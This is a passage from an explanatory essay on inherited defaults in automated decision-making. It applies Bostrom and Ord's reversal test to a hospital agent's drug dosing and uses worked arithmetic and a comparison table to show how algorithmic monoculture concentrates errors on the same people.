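4. If they reject that as well, they owe a reason why the present dose is better than the doses on either side of it. If they have none, status-quo bias is a likely explanation.

LessWrong's *reversal test* quotes the rationale that a quantity with a wide range of possible values has very few local optima, points from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Lifespan is another example, where people who oppose longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the current length is best.

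Suppose the hospital agent has a patient on 20 mg, and its three models predict best doses of 12, 18 and 26 mg, with the benefit falling steadily on either side. Lowering the dose to 18 mg is better under two models and worse under the third, while raising it to 22 mg is better under one and worse under two. The agent therefore keeps the dose at 20 mg, even though that isn't the best dose under any of its models.

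The agent has some justification for keeping the dose at 20 mg, because it is uncertain whether to raise or lower it. But for the same reason, it would leave any starting dose between 12 and 26 mg unchanged, including 14 mg or 24 mg. Its uncertainty therefore doesn't show that 20 mg is the right dose, so the designer should find out where that figure came from.

Inherited caution can be harmless when the demonstrator tested alternatives before settling on an action. A doctor may have raised the dose step by step until the pain stopped, in which case 20 mg is near a local optimum. That defence fails if the ordering software filled in 20 mg.

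Another reply is that changing the dose is itself a burden. Extra monitoring, for example, could outweigh the benefit of a small change in either direction. But that burden usually comes once, while the benefit continues. If the burden is 2 units and the benefit is 0.1 units a day, they are equal after 20 days. Risk is a better reply if the patient might react badly to any new dose. Someone can also defend inaction by appealing to a moral rule, and the test can't refute that defence because it compares only consequences.

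The reversal test is also of little use when the choice is between two different drugs, because that choice has no opposite direction to ask about. Designers can sometimes use the reversed defaults from the deer example instead. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping the status quo, so a failed test is a reason to ask for an explanation, but not by itself a reason to change the dose.

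### What changes when everyone uses the same default

Suppose five assessors each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000 ($0.1^5$). If they all use the same copied default, with the same 10% error rate, all five will reject one in ten.

Either way, a million good applicants receive 500,000 wrong rejections. When assessors err independently, only about ten people are rejected by all of them. When they share a default, 100,000 people are rejected by all of them and have nowhere left to apply. An error rate that is tolerable for one hospital or employer can therefore be intolerable for a whole country, and an audit of any single user would never reveal the problem.

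Partial sharing is nearly as bad. If all five assessors follow the shared default in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, and judge independently in the rest, the rate is

$$0.2\times 0.1 + 0.8\times 0.1^5 \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2,000 times the independent rate.

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that it can lower the quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each decision maker's own judgement. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same pool. A second firm that ranks the candidates itself can notice a good one the first firm missed, but it learns nothing new if it uses the same ranking.

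Second opinions also depend on doctors making different mistakes. If two doctors each miss a problem 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. A shared default that misses it 5% of the time is better than either doctor, but a patient who visits two hospitals that use it will have the problem missed at both 5% of the time, five times as often as with the two doctors.

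In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided how often everyone fails the same person by how often that would happen by chance. In the example of the five assessors, the ratio is 10,000. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, while the effect of building on the same general-purpose model was mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Two hospitals could therefore buy separately trained defaults from different companies and still share errors, if both defaults learned from the same national database. Lehr and colleagues' later face experiments also found a bias shared across companies, with models from three companies each picking the competent-looking face in about nine trials out of ten.

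The figure of one in 100,000 makes human assessors look better than they are, however, because people who trained together also make the same mistakes. The study of Britain's 28 medical schools found that applicants from ethnic minorities were at a disadvantage even though the schools shared no program. Copying makes such agreement complete by removing the occasional assessor who disagrees. It may also make the remaining people more biased, as happened to volunteers who worked with a biased network.

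One advantage of scale is that a designer can correct a shared default everywhere at once, which nobody can do with the habits of 10,000 doctors. Someone looking for errors in a central log can also find one that each doctor would meet only once in a career.

### Questions for judging a default

These arguments suggest several checks to make before leaving an inherited default in place. The option value of waiting depends on whether the agent can make up for the delay later. Because inaction can have hidden victims, a designer should also check who is harmed by waiting and whether that is the person the caution protects. Caution that comes from a doctor's fear of blame protects the doctor, while the patient is harmed by the wait. The painkiller example shows why a designer should check whether the error falls on one group, and the example of the five assessors shows why it matters whether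 every other hospital makes the same error. Finally, trust in familiar actions is justified only if someone would notice when they go wrong.

The table answers these questions for three imaginary defaults.

| | Keep a sleeping pill for one more night | Keep the dose as kidneys fail | Keep a lower painkiller dose for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent make up for the delay? | Usually | Often not | It can treat later pain, not past pain |
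| Who bears the cost? | The patient, slightly | The patient, severely | Patients in that group |
| Does it fall on one group? | Probably not | Mostly people with weak kidneys | Yes |
| Do other hospitals repeat it? | Perhaps, with little harm | Yes, if they share the default | Yes, if they share the records |
| Would anyone notice? | The patient or a nurse | Only with a blood test | Only by comparing groups |

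The answers can't simply be added up. A permanent injury is serious even if it affects everyone equally, and a small unfairness becomes serious if every hospital repeats it for years. The answers also change with the setting. For example, one more night on a sleeping pill is riskier for a frail patient who may fall on the way to the bathroom.

A hospital can do more about the question of noticing errors than about the other four. Suppose specialists review 100 randomly chosen untouched orders every month. If one in 20 is wrong, they will almost certainly find an error in the first month. If one in 1,000 is wrong, they will find one in only about one month in ten. But if all these rarer errors fall on a group that makes up 1% of patients, one in ten of that group's orders is wrong, and specialists who reviewed a random 100 from that group alone would almost certainly find an error in the first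 month.
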